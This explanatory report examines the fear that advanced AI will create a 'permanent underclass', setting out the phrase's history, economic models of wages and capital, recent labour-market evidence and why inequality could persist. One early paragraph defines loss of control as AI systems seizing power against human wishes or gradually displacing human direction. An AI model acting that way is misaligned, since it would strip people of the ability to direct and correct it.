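# Economic disempowerment by AI: the permanent underclass and loss of control

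## What "permanent underclass" means and where the phrase comes from

The permanent underclass is a large part of the population that some people expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to leave unable to earn a living wage, with little capital and no way for them or their descendants to move up. They reason that most people live by selling their work. If machines come to do that work better and more cheaply, employers will stop buying it, income will go to whoever owns the machines, and anyone who owns nothing by then will have lost the usual way to build wealth. *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, a New York Times article by the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026), describes the theory as a belief that people have a limited time to build wealth, after which everyone stays in whatever class they are in.

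Loss of control means that humans collectively, including the rich, can no longer direct or correct the AI systems that run the economy and the state. It could come through a takeover, in which AI systems seize power against human wishes, or through gradual disempowerment, in which many separate decisions to replace people with AI add up to the same result. Unlike a permanent underclass, which benefits the owners of the machines, loss of control need not benefit any humans. The central question of this report is how the two fears relate and whether one outcome could lead to the other.

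Dario Amodei draws a similar distinction in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which treats disempowerment by AI systems and disempowerment by governments as separate dangers. He adds a third danger, that a small group could grow so rich that it effectively controls policy, while ordinary citizens lose their influence because the economy no longer needs them. As the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, Amodei stands to gain from the concentration of wealth he warns about.

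### Four claims in one phrase

The phrase combines four claims: most people lose their wages, they own little that earns an income, their children inherit their position, and they lose the leverage to change any of this. Any one of these can be true even if the other three are false.

Lack of wages, lack of property, inherited position and lack of power can each occur without the others. If machines did all the work in a country and every citizen held an equal share in them, nobody would earn a wage, but nobody would belong to an underclass. Lack of property is even easier to find on its own. A nurse who rents her flat and spends all her salary owns almost nothing that earns income, but she has her pay, her union and her vote, and her daughter may become a surgeon. A village of hereditary weavers can own its looms, have plenty of orders and bargain hard over the price of cloth, even though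 custom bars the weavers' children from other trades. A foreign engineer in an absolute monarchy may have no vote and no right to strike, yet earn well, own a house at home and be able to send her children to any university they like.

The prediction is true only if all four claims are, so it can be unlikely even when each claim seems probable. Someone who gives the loss of wages a 60 per cent chance, and gives each further claim 60 per cent assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 per cent. People who believe the prediction can reply that the claims make one another more likely. People without wages struggle to save, people without savings leave nothing to their children, and workers whom nobody needs cannot threaten to strike. Raising each 60 per cent to 90 per cent gives about 66 per cent for all four. Much of the disagreement is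 therefore about how strongly the claims are linked, and a government could prevent the outcome by permanently preventing any one of them.

### The economic and AI terms

Capital is property that yields an income: machines, buildings, land, patents, software, and the company shares that give people a claim on them. Economists split national income into the labour share, which workers receive as pay, and the capital share, which goes to owners. In a country that produces 100 units a year and pays its workers 60, the labour share is 60 per cent and the capital share 40.

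Suppose AI doubles that country's output to 200 while the labour share drops to 40 per cent. Workers now receive 80, a third more than before. This is relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off in absolute terms but control a shrinking share of the economy. If the labour share fell to 10 per cent instead, workers would receive 20, a third of what they once had, and some could no longer meet their basic needs. This is absolute disempowerment. Both are forms of economic disempowerment, the loss of people's ability to command resources and bargain through their work, spending or property. A permanent underclass need not be destitute, since people who live comfortably on a state benefit but own nothing and can never rise would fit the definition.

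The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For incomes, it is the average gap between two people drawn at random, divided by twice the average income. In a village of ten where one person receives all the income, the result is 0.9, and it approaches 1 as the population grows. The coefficient describes a single point in time, so two countries can have the same value even if families change places every generation in one and never in the other. Because "permanent" means that families stay in the same place across generations, a high Gini coefficient cannot establish that a permanent underclass exists.

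Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Full automation means AI and robots can do all work, including physical work, at least as well and as cheaply as people. The definition includes cost because a robot that cooks well but costs more than a cook won't replace her. Amodei's term, "powerful AI", is closer to AGI. He means a system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it could operate robots and might design them.

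Alignment is the degree to which an AI system or an institution does what people want. A permanent underclass could form even if the AI systems themselves were aligned. Systems that obeyed their owners perfectly could still leave everyone else without work if the owners wanted that or didn't bother to prevent it.

### An older word with two meanings

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought "underclass" into American debate in the early 1960s, most fully in his book *Challenge to Affluence*. He adapted an old-fashioned Swedish word for the lower class and remarked that English seemed to have no equivalent, which he found understandable in a country that thought of itself as classless. His underclass consisted of people without work who were gradually becoming unemployable. He blamed economic development, because technology and the structure of the economy were removing the jobs these people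 could do even as the country grew richer.

The book's forecast did badly at first. The economist Brad DeLong, reintroducing the book in Grasping Reality's *READING* (2026), treats it as predicting an apocalypse that didn't come in the short run, and asks whether the anxiety behind it might still be justified in the long run.

The word then changed its meaning. The sociologist Loïc Wacquant, in his history of the concept, traces it from Myrdal's structural idea to a behavioural one that took hold in Washington, and calls the result a "racialized folk devil" of the inner-city ghetto. By 1982 the journalist Ken Auletta was writing about people outside the regular labour market as long-term welfare recipients and a source of violent crime. Academic researchers took up the same themes. In *Defining and Measuring the Underclass*, a 1989 special issue from the University of Wisconsin's poverty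 institute, Danziger, Ellwood and colleagues asked whether the underclass was growing, whether "dependency" came from choices, confidence or culture, and how black female-headed families originated. No article title in the issue mentions machines or automation.

Sun traces the word to the 1960s and to factory workers whom automation had left behind. This describes Myrdal's usage accurately, but it skips the later decades when "underclass" acquired most of its associations and many Americans came to hear it as a judgement on how poor people behave. The AI version returns to Myrdal's explanation that technology creates the underclass. But Myrdal meant a minority at the bottom of an affluent society, whereas the AI version includes nearly everyone who lacks capital.

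### From a joke on X to the New York Times

The phrase spread in its current form as a joke on the social network X, often as a countdown of the months left to escape the permanent underclass. It is unclear who coined it. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* (2026), an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, Sun said the idea had been spreading in the Bay Area for about a year, especially among people working in AI and start-ups. The phrase was also known in cryptocurrency circles, and the host of the podcast Bankless introduced it in *AI Populism* (2026) as one his audience was "all too familiar with".

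A 2025 New Yorker column brought the phrase to general readers, along with a lasting attribution to Leopold Aschenbrenner. *AI might be creating a 'permanent underclass'*, columnist Van Badham's response to the magazine, credited him with the prediction and called him an OpenAI employee. He had already left OpenAI when he published *Situational Awareness* (2024), the long essay series that made his name.

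Aschenbrenner appears to be wrongly credited with the wording. Neither his introduction nor his chapter summaries contain the word "underclass". They cover the speed of AI progress, the build-out of data centres, the security of the laboratories, the control of systems smarter than people, and the contest with China. The research firm Pulsar, in *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, found that he never appears to have used the phrase on any public forum, though he came to personify it. He did supply the date for the countdown joke by calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

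Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the older word "underclass" in an essay of January 2026. He wrote that AI was advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, so it would displace people of lower intellectual ability first, whatever their occupation. Retraining helps much less when someone's general ability has lost its value than when only a particular skill has. Amodei feared that people whose general ability had lost its value could form an "unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'". He did not call it permanent or mention inheritance in that passage, so his claim is narrower than the meme, although he also expects AI to be able to do everything eventually.

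Sun's article appeared on April 30, 2026, and drew quick rebuttals. By her account, the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed the idea as crazy. In *A Permanent AI-Driven Underclass?*, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz (2026) answered "Maybe, But Likely Not", because he thought the prophecy was too pessimistic about human nature. Some of this criticism addressed claims Sun had not made. She had reported that most economists and AI experts do not expect the extreme scenario, and in a follow-up post, *notes on AI, labor, and China*, she wrote that she had no idea how AI would transform work in the very long term.

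### What people in AI companies say in private

Sun interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy specialists for the article. She found that the staff assigned to study the economic effects of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had plenty of worries and good ideas, but that the companies themselves had made limited commitments. She also noted that industry sources generally voiced more extreme worry about jobs in private, then turned optimistic once she began recording. In her interview with Truex, she added that some people at AI laboratories and venture capital firms wanted her to write the story but worked for employers that restricted what they could say. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview with Sun, writes that Sun asked AI researchers what they would advise an ordinary 17-year-old, and that almost all of them replied that they had no idea and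 doubted that many jobs would remain.

She told Truex that few of these people sincerely expect a permanent underclass in the full sense. She encountered a weaker view nearly everywhere, that AI would by default increase inequality and make it harder to move up.

Companies differ in how much of this they make public. Several of Sun's unnamed sources said that OpenAI's team under the lobbyist Chris Lehane appeared to give low priority to studies that might produce unflattering results, including long-run economic forecasts. Lehane told her that he wanted economists to inform policy rather than pursue "niche" academic work. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly in 2021 that AI would shift power from labour to capital and leave most people worse off unless policy adapted. Anthropic's leaders are openly gloomy about jobs, and when Sun asked its co-founder Jack Clark whether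 he expected a permanent underclass, he called it "basically a societal choice". The contrast between private dread and public optimism therefore applies to many employees, but much less to company leaders.

Sun reported from inside a social circle, which limits her evidence. She worked in the technology industry for years, many of her sources are friends or acquaintances, and worried people had the most reason to seek her out. She doesn't count how many people held each belief. Truex raised with her the suspicion that executives exaggerate the power of AI because it raises the value of their companies. Sun replied that Altman and Amodei had toned down their warnings as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public, which would be odd if the warnings had been marketing. That is decent evidence that the warnings were sincere, but not much evidence that they were accurate. Sun herself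 thinks insiders overestimate how easily AI will replace other jobs, because the job they know best is programming. Code comes with abundant training data, sits entirely inside a computer, and either runs or fails, while most work has none of these properties.

### Status anxiety among the well paid

A less flattering reading is that the phrase expresses highly paid people's fear of missing a still larger fortune. A press report, *Is 500k in SF the permanent underclass* (2026), describes a quarrel in San Francisco over a post by Das, who claimed that people earning under $500,000 could work their whole lives and "never get there". Someone earning half a million dollars a year does not fit the definition of an underclass. They earn many times a living wage and can buy capital every month, so the complaint is about rank. Locals had begun to tire of the phrase, and the founder Tracy Chou put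 it on a list of overused San Francisco expressions, next to "agency" and "taste". Jokes also use the phrase to talk about rank. Pulsar reproduced an August 2026 X post in which Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told his readers that they were in the permanent underclass because they were not at Aschenbrenner's wedding.

Sun interprets the phrase more sympathetically. Software engineers used to earn six-figure salaries at 22 and automate other people's jobs, but now they see layoffs and wonder who would support them if their own skills lost their value. She told Truex that people in their twenties commonly say they took a particular job because they have to escape the permanent underclass. Steven Adler, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, told her that people take lucrative AI work despite ethical doubts because they expect few later chances to make money. This belief speeds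 up the automation they fear, since it leads talented people to join the companies that are trying to automate work.

Readers outside the industry had less sympathy for the engineers. When the article spread on Instagram, one of the two most common replies was that America already has an underclass and technology workers were only now realising they could fall into it. But ordinary voters share the underlying worry. In polling that the Democratic strategist David Shor presented to AI employees in February 2026, 72 per cent were concerned that AI "drives down wages for people like you". The figure deserves some caution because Shor was speaking at a fund-raiser for a campaign on that issue, but the question was about voters' own pay rather than social status in San Francisco.

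## How automation could take away wages

The voters in Shor's polling feared for their pay. Whether AI will lower it depends on how AI changes the value of an hour's work. For about two centuries, machines have mostly raised that value. A driver with a lorry moves far more than a porter with a sack, so employers pay her more. People who expect a permanent underclass think AI will break this pattern, because a self-driving lorry doesn't need a driver. Economists describe the difference between these two cases with a production function, a formula for how much an economy can make from its capital and labour.

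### A smaller share can still mean a higher wage

A common production function is Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r), where Y is total output, K is capital and L is labour. The number a sets how much weight capital carries, and r sets how easily capital can replace labour. Economists usually measure this ease by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). At an elasticity of 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use 2 per cent more machines per worker. Accumulating capital raises capital's share of income if the elasticity is above 1, when capital and labour are called gross substitutes, and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1, when they are called gross complements.

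Take a = 1/3 and set K and L both to 1. Output is 1, of which owners receive a third and workers two thirds. Then give the same workers a hundred times as much capital. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output, which gives these results:

| | Output | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 100 times the capital, elasticity 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.5% | 1.49 |
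| 100 times the capital, elasticity 2 | 16 | 83% | 2.67 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, there are soon too few people to operate the extra machines. Owners have a hundred times as much capital but together earn about a forty-fifth of their old income, while wages rise about 2.2 times. At an elasticity of 2, owners take 83 per cent of output and the workers' share falls from two thirds to a sixth. Wages still rise fourfold because output grows to 16 times its old level. These workers are disempowered relative to owners, yet they are better paid than workers in the economy where machines cannot easily replace people.

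Past evidence points to an elasticity below 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which robustly found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. In rich countries, capital has historically received 20 to 40 per cent of income and workers the rest. Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity to rise above 1 once robots no longer need human help. Wealth could then compound without raising wages enough to correct the imbalance.

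The capital share can keep rising without reaching 100 per cent. The economist Albrecht (2026) points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that reaching 100 per cent requires either perfect substitution or capital that grows forever relative to labour. Capital keeps growing only while its return covers depreciation and still rewards people for saving. Rapid progress in AI makes such a return harder to achieve, since each new generation of chips destroys the value of the last. Albrecht finds it plausible that the capital share could climb to 60 or 70 per cent and stop. But he goes too far in treating labour as worthless under perfect substitution. In the function above, perfect substitution means r = 1, and the wage then stays the same however much capital accumulates.

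### When wages do fall

More capital never lowers the wage in that function, but AI can lower it by acting as extra labour. Suppose output is Y = K^(1/3) (L + A)^(2/3), where A is work done by AI that is interchangeable with human work, and K is all other capital, such as buildings and vehicles. With K and L at 1 and no AI, the wage is two thirds. Adding seven units of AI labour gives the economy eight times as much effective labour. Output quadruples, but each unit of labour has an eighth as much other capital. The wage is proportional to the cube root of that ratio, so it halves to one third.

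The loss need not last. The return on buildings and vehicles has quadrupled, so investors have a strong reason to make more of them. Once other capital has also grown eightfold, each worker has as much of it as before and the wage is back at two thirds. But output is now eight times its original level and people's pay is only a twelfth of it, so a government that taxes mainly wages would collect no more than it did at the start. The wage also recovers only as fast as firms can build this capital, and they can't copy a warehouse or a power station overnight as they can software.

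Wages could fall because the supply of land can't grow with the rest of the economy. Suppose a tenth of income goes to owners of land and other inputs in fixed supply. If all other inputs grow eightfold, wages settle about 19 per cent below their old level, and if they grow a thousandfold, wages fall by half. A general productivity gain of about 23 per cent would cancel the first loss, and a doubling of productivity would cancel the second. Whether scarce land lowers wages therefore depends on how quickly AI raises productivity compared with how quickly it multiplies the number of workers. Energy could cause the same problem if data centres outbid households for electricity, although people can build more generators.

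### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks are gross complements, so the economy needs some of each.

At first, wages rise as machines take over more tasks, because plentiful machines increase total output and make the tasks that only people can do more valuable. Later, displaced workers crowd into the few tasks that remain. Eventually there are too many workers for those tasks, so some have to compete with machines, and everybody's wage drops to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

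Wages can collapse long before full automation. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. Wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent before machines can do 91 per cent. Rising wages early in automation would therefore be poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

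New capital pushes wages up, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios of automation and capital growth, starting from an economy in which workers receive 66 per cent of income.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
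| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

With the chosen values, the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output and falls to 0.5, a loss of nearly two thirds. In the AGI scenarios it stays there while the economy goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year. That growth rate depends on assumptions about the productivity of capital and the patience of savers, so it is an illustration, not a forecast. Under the same assumptions, if human tasks never run out, wages keep rising as long as those tasks shrink by less than 18 per cent a year.

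The outlook for wages is worse in Korinek and Suh's model when some inputs, such as land, are in fixed supply. If those inputs receive a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour loses its scarcity value after about 25 years. Their basic model leaves out other technical progress, however. When they let AI speed up research as well, the returns to every input rise, including wages.

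Korinek and Suh's model has a single representative household that owns all the capital, so the household grows richer from profits even if its wages collapse. They therefore show how the first of the four claims in the phrase could come true, but not how the other three could.

### A wage set by the price of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what people would earn if computers could do all valuable work. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that AGI exists and that the world's supply of computing keeps growing without limit. Computing is still limited at any given moment, so using a chip to translate contracts means not using it to design bridges.

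A person's wage then equals the value of the computing needed to replace her. Suppose the computing needed to do an hour of a translator's work rents for $12. No employer will pay her more than $12 an hour, since a machine can do the same work for that price. Her pay also won't fall far below $12, because hiring her frees $12 of computing for other uses, and employers will compete for her. If AI became twice as efficient at everything, replacing her would take half as much computing, but each unit of computing would produce twice as much, so her real wage would not change. It would fall if AI became more efficient at translation in particular.

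Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not have to. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Hospitality, crafts and live performance may be supplementary. AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, while people may still do some supplementary work. But pay for supplementary work can never exceed the cost of automating it, so that pay cannot keep up with a growing economy. Workers' share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows.

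That decline could take a long time, because AGI could exist for some time before there is enough computing to replace most workers. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. If AI needed as many operations as a brain does, those computers would match the brainpower of between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Computing would have to grow at least tens of thousands of times to match that of all humanity. The figure for the world's computers dates from 2023, and AI may need far fewer operations than a brain for many jobs, so the gap may be much smaller.

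Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and carried on as before, they would produce as much as they used to. So if a competitive economy employs them elsewhere, they must be adding at least that much there. Some individuals can still lose badly, because the proof covers only the sum of all wages.

This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios, because the two results have different starting points. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has labour and no computing. Korinek and Suh start with plenty of machines that require workers, and their workers lose nearly two thirds of their pay because full automation removes that advantage. The wage that remains in their model is also exactly what people would earn if machines could do nothing.

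Workers who left for an AI-free zone today would need land, energy and tools, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that his proof breaks down when such inputs are scarce. He replies that AGI would help expand their supply. He also argues that combined income from wages and scarce inputs would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor", though some people, such as tenants with no savings, own none of these inputs.

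How suddenly workers lose wages depends on what limits automation. If the method for automating a job exists but computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but the method is missing, firms adopt it as soon as it works. Workers whose last distinctive skill has just been automated take an immediate pay cut, while those whose work AI still can't do may earn large temporary premiums.

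### Reasons wages might hold up

Under the principle of **comparative advantage**, people can gain from trading with a partner who is better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can produce 100 reports or 10 meals, while a person can produce one report or one meal in an hour. The AI system gives up ten reports for each meal it makes, and the person gives up only one, so both gain if the person cooks and trades meals for reports. The podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin point out in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that even a system as far above people as people are above ants has opportunity costs, and could therefore gain from some trade.

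Restrepo argues that a large enough AI economy will produce both goods itself and set the price of one relative to the other. A meal then trades for ten reports, and the cook earns one meal's worth an hour however rich everyone else becomes. This gives her a wage floor that doesn't fall as AI multiplies, which is better than many pessimists allow. But this holds only if she can get a kitchen and ingredients. If the AI economy bids up the price of land and energy, she may not earn enough to eat, even with a comparative advantage in cooking.

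When machines make some things very cheap, people spend more of their income on whatever still needs human work. This is the **Baumol effect**, named after the economist William Baumol, who noted that a string quartet needs as many players as it ever did, yet musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's. Trammell and Patel accept that the labour share could even rise if people remained a bottleneck for some important goods. This happens in the table above at an elasticity of 0.5, and the historical estimates support this outcome.

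However, those estimates cover machines that people operate, so they are weak evidence about machines that can also do the operator's job. The Baumol effect lasts only as long as there are essential tasks that machines can't do, and in Restrepo's model they can eventually do all of them. Even before then, the effect may not protect most workers, since a laid-off bookkeeper would gain little from a shortage of surgeons. Korinek and Suh find that if workers' skills differ, automation can leave an ever-smaller group of superstars with growing wages while most workers lose out.

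**Demand for human service.** Some customers will want a person even when a machine does the job equally well. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing after full automation becomes technically possible. Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer a human if the machine were much better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

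That is persuasive about medicine, where people mainly want to get well. It is much less persuasive where people want a human to do the work, as in a football match or a confession. Computing cannot supply a human priest, so the assumption behind Restrepo's result does not hold there. But total wages would depend on how much of this work people bought. If buyers spent a tenth of their income on it, and all of that went to workers, the economy would have to grow sixfold before workers earned as much in total as they do today with a 60 per cent share. That would take about 90 years at 2 per cent growth, or about 11 years at the growth rates in the AGI scenarios.

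**Slow adoption.** Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that only 3.7 per cent of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT. Delay would help workers in Korinek and Suh's model because it gives capital time to accumulate. They find that deliberately slowing automation could bring workers large gains, though the loss of output would grow over time. If the tasks that only people can do eventually run out, however, delay only postpones the wage collapse, which helps someone near retirement much more than a child.

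### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The paper follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate. It finds no sign of widespread job losses. After November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, employment rose by about 6 per cent in the sample overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

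Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them instead of to help them do the tasks.

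Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Base pay has not changed much. So far, the data show fewer openings for beginners but no sign of the wage collapse in the models.

Timing is the main argument against blaming AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that people who graduated from 2022 onwards took longer to find a first job in exposed occupations, but that the deterioration began months before ChatGPT existed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen over three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs. A generally weak job market for young workers would explain both findings.

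It would not easily explain why the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers kept growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it. AI may plausibly explain part of the recent widening, but it is a poor explanation for the earlier trouble.

Studies have found different effects of AI on employment. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports on research by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs covering more than 21,000 American firms. Among those that spent most on AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12 per cent in the two years after adoption. This is evidence against the idea that heavy users of AI have already stopped employing beginners, but it doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because firms that are already expanding may buy more software.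 By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of Britain in which firms with high AI exposure slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff. It also cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on total employment.

A study cited in the safety report found that four months after ChatGPT's release, freelance writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. Other research found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24 per cent. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, as summarised by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan in August 2026, argue that such differences depend on which parts of a job are automated. If automation removes the simple parts, the remaining work requires scarcer expertise and pays more, though it may employ fewer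 people. Pay falls if automation replaces the expertise itself, because more people can then do the job.

None of this had reached the wider American labour market by early August 2026. Al Bayan reported that unemployment claims were low and that July layoff announcements were the lowest in two years.

### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, but forecast annual economic growth of only 2.5 per cent and a small decline in the share of adults working or looking for work, in line with an ageing population. Economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results.

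The researchers also asked what would happen in the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Under that scenario, the median expert expected labour force participation to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop, or roughly 10 million jobs. Economists expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80 per cent of wealth by then, up from 71 per cent in 2025 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Their uncertainty was wide, and HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives a range for participation from 45.5 per cent at the 10th percentile to 61 per cent at the 90th.

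In these answers, more than half of adults would still be in the labour force, which fits Sun's report that most economists do not expect the extreme scenario. But the survey described AI that is better than people at many tasks, while wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model when AI can do all or nearly all tasks. People who need an income may also keep working when wages fall, so participation is an imperfect guide to pay. The experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how capable it would become, so faster progress in AI would not by itself bring them to agreement.

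## Why the resulting inequality could last

A collapse in wages would create a permanent underclass only if people who owned nothing at that point could never acquire capital afterwards. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would have roughly this effect. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow across generations until a war or a spendthrift heir resets it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, but that inequality probably will grow this way in the future.

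### The correction that full automation would remove

Piketty observed that rich people save a larger part of their income and earn higher returns on their savings, which should steadily widen the gap between their wealth and everyone else's. This has tended not to happen, and Trammell and Patel explain why by comparing capital to water in a desert. If one landowner digs a new well, he earns more. But if all the landowners dig, the price of water falls so far that together they earn less than before, and the people who buy water gain.

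As long as machines needed operators, the rich raised demand for workers when they invested their savings in more machines, and this raised the pay of people who had saved nothing. Full automation would remove this limit on inequality, because a robot that needs no operator stays useful however many robots there are.

The argument needs four more premises. Capital must start out in few hands. Some people must keep saving more, or earning higher returns, than others. Families must be able to pass on their fortunes intact. Governments and wars must not break those fortunes up. Trammell and Patel do not claim that anyone would starve. In a note added in January 2026, they say people might still work under full automation and that wages might even be very high.

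### How unequal incomes could become

Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient of American incomes before redistribution at 0.42 and that of wealth at 0.75. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital, and every kind of capital became equally productive, incomes would be as unequal as wealth, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.75.

Trammell and Patel expect inequality to go higher because poorer people own little of the capital that would gain most in value. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, but an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy, and company shares would gain much more. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. These figures imply a Gini coefficient of about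 0.9 for share ownership, even without counting differences within each group. Ownership of start-ups is more unequal still.

As an illustration, they suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at 0.95 if everyone then saved the same share of their income, earned the same return, faced the same tax rate and suffered no sudden losses. A country would have that coefficient if 5% of its people shared all the income equally. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The 0.95 was not calculated from a model, and it describes incomes before taxes and benefits, so living standards could be much less unequal. But even 0.75, which requires no assumptions about houses or start-ups, would exceed South Africa's figure.

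### Two families over fifty years

Suppose two families each own $100,000 of capital, have no wages, and earn 20 per cent a year after replacing worn-out equipment. The first reinvests 90 per cent of its income, so its wealth grows by 18 per cent a year. The second reinvests half, so its wealth grows by 10 per cent. After 50 years the first family has about $393 million and the second about $11.7 million. The first is then about 33 times richer than the second, although the second is also 117 times richer than it was at the start. The first family spends only $2,000 in the first year, while the second spends $10,000, and its spending takes about 23 years to overtake the second's.

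If two families reinvested the same share, one that started out a hundred times richer would still be a hundred times richer after 50 years. For their fortunes to diverge, one family must keep saving a larger share than the other. The rich need not be thriftier by nature, since, as Trammell and Patel point out, whoever persistently saves more, for whatever reason, eventually joins the richest.

Unequal returns have a similar effect. If both families reinvest 90 per cent, but one earns 20 per cent and the other 15, the first is seven times richer after 50 years. Large investors can afford better advice, and Piketty found that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010. Large investors can also buy into companies that are closed to everyone else. Much of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand by taking customers from established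 ones. Most of these firms are private while they expand, so only founders, early employees and private investors own a part.

Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't assess and that the firm can't reveal without helping its rivals. Small investors, who can't investigate the firm, will pay less for a share than large investors who can. Extreme inequality would strengthen the trend toward private ownership, because a firm would gain little from selling shares to a public with hardly any money.

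AI could also narrow the gap in returns by making it cheaper to value such firms or to pool small savings. Trammell and Patel accept this but think the gap is unlikely to close completely. The case for ever-growing inequality is therefore weaker than the case for inequality that stays at the same level, but a permanent underclass requires only the latter. Both families in the example started with capital, whereas the quarter of Americans who have none would earn nothing even at a 20 per cent return.

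### Careers, companies and inheritance

Today, people without capital catch up by saving from their wages. Suppose one family has $1 million and another has $10,000. Both earn 5 per cent a year on their capital, and each saves $20,000 a year from its wages. The first family starts out 100 times as rich as the second, but after 30 years it is only about four times as rich. If neither family had wages and both reinvested all their returns, the first would remain 100 times as rich.

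Some people rise by founding companies. A founder with no money can keep a large part of her firm because investors need her talent and can't easily buy it elsewhere. Rudolf Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, argued in an essay on capital after AGI that AI would close this route too, by doing the work of entrepreneurs as well as employees. In his scenario, everyone has equally good AI investment advisers and earns the same return, so each person's share of wealth stays the same however fast the economy grows. His best case is a much richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone lives well, but people are important only because of something they or their family did before AGI. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised and answered the essay on Astral Codex Ten.

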